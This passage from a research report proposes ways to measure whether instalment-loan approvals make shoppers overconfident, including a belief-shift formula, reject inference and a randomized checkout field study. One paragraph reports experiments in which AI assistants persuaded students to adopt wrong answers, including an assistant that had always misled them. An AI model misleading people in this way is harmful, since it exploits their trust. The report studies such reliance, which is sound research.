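However, the form of the question can affect the answer. Fan, Liang and Peng (2022), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that people react too little to news when they judge an underlying state, and too much when they forecast an outcome. "Are you someone who can afford this?" asks about a state, while "Will you manage these payments?" asks for a forecast. If a study used one wording before the approval and the other afterwards, the answers could differ because of the wording, even if people's beliefs had not changed.

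When a person's belief changes after an approval, the change could come from the information the approval conveys or from the credit it provides. Yin separated the two with the random-selection notice, which removed the information but left the credit. A lender cannot honestly tell a shopper that she was approved at random, but it can tell her what it did not check. If her belief then falls, she had been relying on a check that never happened. This comparison cannot show whether her new belief is accurate.

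Researchers can also measure how far people's choices differ from the advice they receive, as studies of robo-advisers do with portfolios. An approval is only a yes or a no, so here it is better to compare what a shopper planned to spend before the approval with what she spends afterwards. This comparison doesn't show why she changed her plan or whether the change was sensible.

Only a comparison with later events can show whether people were right. D'Acunto, Weber and Yin (2024), in *Subjective Income Expectations and Household Debt Cycles*, matched survey answers to transactions and credit records. After an unexpected rise in income, people expected to earn more than they later did. They also spent and borrowed more, and more of them defaulted when the money did not arrive. An instalment lender could also match beliefs to outcomes, but only for groups, because one shopper who was 90% sure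 of managing the repayments and then struggled may have been unlucky. If 280 of 1,000 shoppers who were that sure struggled, the group was overconfident.

None of these records can replace the others. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. The probabilities people gave did not map consistently onto their yes-or-no decisions. Biswas and Lin point out that conversation logs show what users say next but leave their private beliefs and later decisions largely unobserved.

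### Why average trust is not enough

People can trust approvals by the right amount on average and still trust each one too much or too little. The loose check from the start of this report raised a shopper's chance of coping from 60% to 63%, and the strict check raised it to 76%. If shoppers become 10 points more confident after passing either check, their confidence rises 7 points too much for the loose check and 6 points too little for the strict one.

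| | Loose check | Strict check | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in belief | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Rise that the check justifies | 3 points | 16 points | 9.5 points |
| Difference | 7 too many | 6 too few | 0.5 too many |

The average looks almost perfect, but the shoppers are not telling the checks apart. A simple measure of whether they do is

responsiveness = (rise after strict check − rise after loose check) / (justified rise after strict check − justified rise after loose check)

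Responsiveness here is (10 − 10) / (16 − 3) = 0. If belief had risen by 8 points after the loose check and 12 after the strict one, responsiveness would be 4 / 13, or about 0.3. A value of 1 means people respond to the difference between the checks exactly as much as they should.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people usually know which way to change their minds but not how far, so they make too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence. They saw this pattern in two kinds of experiment, and also in sports betting and financial markets. An approval that barely separates those who will cope from those who won't is weak evidence, so people are likely to make too much of it.

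Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction for decisions. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the advice when it differs from her own judgement. They divide the loss from her mistakes into reliance loss, which comes from following advice too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions. Suppose ten hesitant shoppers receive approvals and five of them would cope if they went ahead. If exactly five go ahead, there is no reliance loss, but they could be the five who would struggle, which would be discrimination loss.

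Separating how often people follow an AI from whether they follow it on the right questions can change the remedy. In an earlier experiment with law school entrance questions, the researchers had blamed disappointing results on people following the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it too often, but that this did little harm to their results. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling people to trust the AI less would therefore have done little good. They needed help to see when it was likely to be wrong.

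Jones and colleagues' experiments offer a way to test this directly, because they controlled how often the adviser was right. In the experiment where 61% of students switched to the side of an assistant that had always misled them, assistants overall won students over in 82% of final conversations when arguing for a wrong answer and 76% when arguing for a right one. The difference could be due to chance, but students clearly weren't favouring the right answers. In a later experiment, people learned the correct answer after each conversation. They switched to the AI adviser's side 90% of the time if it had been right in all four earlier conversations and 55% if it had been right in half. A researcher could adapt the design to lending by varying how thorough the lender's check is and measuring whether people's beliefs change with it.

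### The excess belief shift

When an approval makes people more confident, part of the increase is justified, because approved applicants do manage somewhat better than applicants in general. The formula subtracts that part:

excess belief shift = (stated belief after approval − stated belief before) − (outcome rate among the approved − outcome rate among all applicants)

In an invented example, applicants put their chance of managing the payments at 82% before the decision, and approved applicants put it at 90% afterwards. In fact, 69% of all applicants would manage the payments, as would 72% of those the lender approves.

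(90 − 82) − (72 − 69) = 8 − 3 = 5 percentage points

Approved applicants put their chances at 90%, but the true rate is 72%, so they overestimate by 18 points. Of these, 13 points were there before the approval (82 − 69), and the approval added the other 5. A clearer result screen might remove the 5 points. To reduce the 13, the lender would have to act earlier, for example by asking people to work out their monthly budget before they apply. An excess shift of zero would mean only that the approval had not made people's beliefs less accurate, not that those beliefs were accurate.

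#### What the formula assumes

The outcome measured must match the question customers were asked. If a researcher asks customers whether they can manage the repayments without cutting essentials but counts only missed instalments, 95% may appear to have managed, and their confidence will look justified even if some cut essentials to pay.

All applicants, including those the lender later refuses, must be equally likely to answer the question beforehand. Suppose applicants know their own chances perfectly. Those the lender approves would say 72% both before and after, because the approval tells them nothing new. A researcher who surveyed only them would calculate (72 − 72) − (72 − 69) = −3 and wrongly conclude that they had ignored good news. If all applicants answer beforehand, their average answer is 69%, and the excess shift is correctly zero.

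The formula also assumes that an approval justifies the same rise in percentage points at every starting level, which is only roughly true. In the example, an approval multiplies the odds of managing by about 1.16. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 82% should move to about 84%, so the justified rise is 2 points and the excess is closer to 6. The simple formula is good enough to compare two result screens shown to similar people, but a study of very confident applicants should use the odds.

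#### The people the lender refused

The outcome rate among all applicants is the hardest number to obtain, because nobody can observe how refused applicants would have managed a loan. Suppose the lender in the example approves 80% of applicants. For the rate among all applicants to be 69%, 57% of the refused would have to manage, since 0.80 × 72 + 0.20 × 57 = 69. A researcher who assumed that the refused would do as well as the approved would calculate an excess shift of 8 points. One who assumed that none of them would manage would calculate −6.4 points and conclude that people trust approvals too little.

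The problem grows with the share of applicants a lender turns away. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses the 2012 records of the American online lender LendingClub, which made 53,367 loans and refused 337,277 applications, or 86% of the total. The records include repayment outcomes for the borrowers but not for the refused applicants.

The best solution is to lend to a random sample of people the lender would normally refuse. Few researchers had been able to get such data before Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used data from a lender of small loans in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. They found that testing a credit model only on accepted customers gives misleading results, and that statistical guesses about refused applicants can improve the model only modestly.

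Bücker (2026) explains in *The price of a weak shadow variable* why one common kind of guess fails. This kind of guess needs a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the lender's decision. Bücker found no usable characteristic in the credit study he reanalysed or in a second, much larger study. We should expect this, because a lender that wants to be repaid will already have used whatever predicts repayment.

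The random sample doesn't need to be large. With 150 such loans, the estimated share of refused applicants who would manage has a standard error of about 4 points. Refused applicants are only a fifth of all applicants in the example, so this adds less than 1 point to the standard error of the overall rate.

The lender would be giving loans to people it expects to have trouble, which is an ethical problem. It could keep the amounts small and write off the debt of anyone who struggles, but borrowers must not know about the write-offs in advance, or they may behave differently. In Britain the lender would probably have to leave out anyone who failed the affordability assessment.

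If random loans are impossible, the researcher can calculate how few of the refused applicants would have to have managed for the conclusion to change. In the example, the excess shift stays above zero as long as more than 32% of them would have managed. At exactly 32%, the share of all applicants who would have managed is 0.80 × 72% + 0.20 × 32% = 64%, so the justified rise is 72 − 64 = 8 points and the excess shift is zero. If debt advisers who know similar borrowers think 32% is implausibly low, the approval has probably made people too confident.

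### A field study for an instalment lender

An instalment lender could measure all this at its own checkout. It would include only applicants for whom the rules allow a light check, and would ask them all to consent to a fuller one so that everyone sees the same application form. It would then randomly assign them to four groups before making any decision.

| Group | What the lender checks | What approved applicants read |
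|---|---|---|
| A | Credit record | "Approved" |
| B | Credit record | "Approved. We checked how you have repaid other debts. We did not check your income or bills." |
| C | Credit record, income and spending | "Approved" |
| D | Credit record, income and spending | "Approved. We checked how you have repaid other debts, your income and your bills." |

People in groups A and C see the same word, so their beliefs should rise by about the same amount even though group C's approval is more dependable. If the explanations work, belief should rise less in group B than in group D, by an amount close to the real difference between the two checks. A gap of zero would mean that shoppers had ignored what the lender told them.

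#### What to ask

Before the decision, half of the applicants would estimate their chance of managing the payments. The others would do so only after an approval. The formula uses only averages, so nobody has to answer twice or feel obliged to repeat an earlier answer. Another random group would answer no questions, to show whether being asked makes people think harder and buy less. Independent researchers should collect the answers and promise not to pass them to the lender, because applicants may otherwise exaggerate their prospects.

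After the result, approved applicants would also say what they think the lender checked and what they would have done if the lender had refused them. If answers typically vary by about 25 points around the average, a study with roughly 1,100 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two screens.

#### Outcomes at 90 days

After 90 days, the researchers would check whether people had managed in the sense of the original question. With people's consent, bank records would show overdrafts, late fees and new borrowing. A survey would cover what the records miss, such as buying less food or leaving the heating off. People in difficulty may be the least likely to reply, so the researchers should compare the bank records of people who replied with those of people who did not. A 90-day window suits a plan that ends within three months but would miss trouble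 late in a 12-month one.

#### Harms to watch for

A frank result screen can deter people whom credit would have helped, such as a parent who needs to replace a broken washing machine. Comparing groups A and B would show this. Suppose, with invented figures, that of every 1,000 approved applicants, 700 buy after the plain screen and 196 of them struggle, while 640 buy after the frank screen and 156 of them struggle. The frank screen prevented 60 purchases. If it doesn't change how the remaining buyers get on, 40 of those purchases would have caused trouble and the other 20 would not.

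Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the 60 people did instead. Some may have saved up, and others may have gone to a more expensive lender. The researchers should follow everyone who applied, including those who didn't buy, and decide in advance how much extra high-cost borrowing would make them stop the study. Group D has the opposite risk. Its message is accurate, but it could make people confident enough to take on a second plan elsewhere, which the lender's check did not cover.

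### When no outcome can settle the question

The measures so far assess affordability, which can be checked against an outcome, but suitability often can't be. Ninety days later, the shopper may have made every payment comfortably and still have been better off keeping her old sofa and saving for four months. That depends on how much she minds the old sofa, which bank records don't show.

In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) object to the whole idea of calibrated trust. They describe a hiker in a storm who asks an AI system which path to take. It correctly recommends the shorter one, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. Knowing that the recommendation was accurate does not tell us whether the hiker decided well. They argue that calibration requires a correct answer, stable preferences and a fixed question, and that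 many real decisions have none of these. They make the same criticism of Guo and colleagues' framework, which works only once somebody has decided what counts as a good result.

The point about preferences applies strongly to credit, because an approval can change what a shopper wants as well as what she believes. She may come for a £600 sofa, see that she could have a £900 one, and then find the cheaper one shabby. If a researcher later asks whether the purchase suited her, she will judge it by a standard that the approval has already changed.

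One partial measure is to count choices that are worse by almost anyone's standards, such as paying interest on a sofa when the same shop offers the shopper an interest-free plan on otherwise identical terms. A researcher can do this without knowing the shopper's tastes, just as Lambrecht and colleagues could count purchases of an asset that nobody should hold, but it catches only the clearest mistakes.

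Asking people three months later whether they would make the same choice again covers more cases. People tend to defend what they have bought, so the answers will be too favourable. But if the researcher has randomly varied the result screen, this bias should be similar in each group, and a difference between the groups is still evidence of the screen's effect.

A third option is to see whether independent judges agree, as Vardi and Sedoc did to check their test of AI recommendations. A researcher could give five debt advisers the shopper's full finances and ask whether the loan suits her. If they split three to two, she has little reason to be 95% sure that it does. But all five could agree and still be wrong, for example because they share a prejudice against buying furniture on credit.

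Benk and Sokol would rather judge how people decide than how things turn out. They admit this is hard to accept, since few people would call the hiker's choice a success. For an approval, some of the decision process is easy to observe. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely, and a shopper hoping for approval may likewise stop thinking once she gets it. The lender's site can record whether she goes back to look at a cheaper sofa, changes the length of the plan, or leaves and returns the next day. If fewer people do any of this after reading "Approved" than after reading what the lender checked, the word is cutting their deliberation short, even if most are happy with the sofa.
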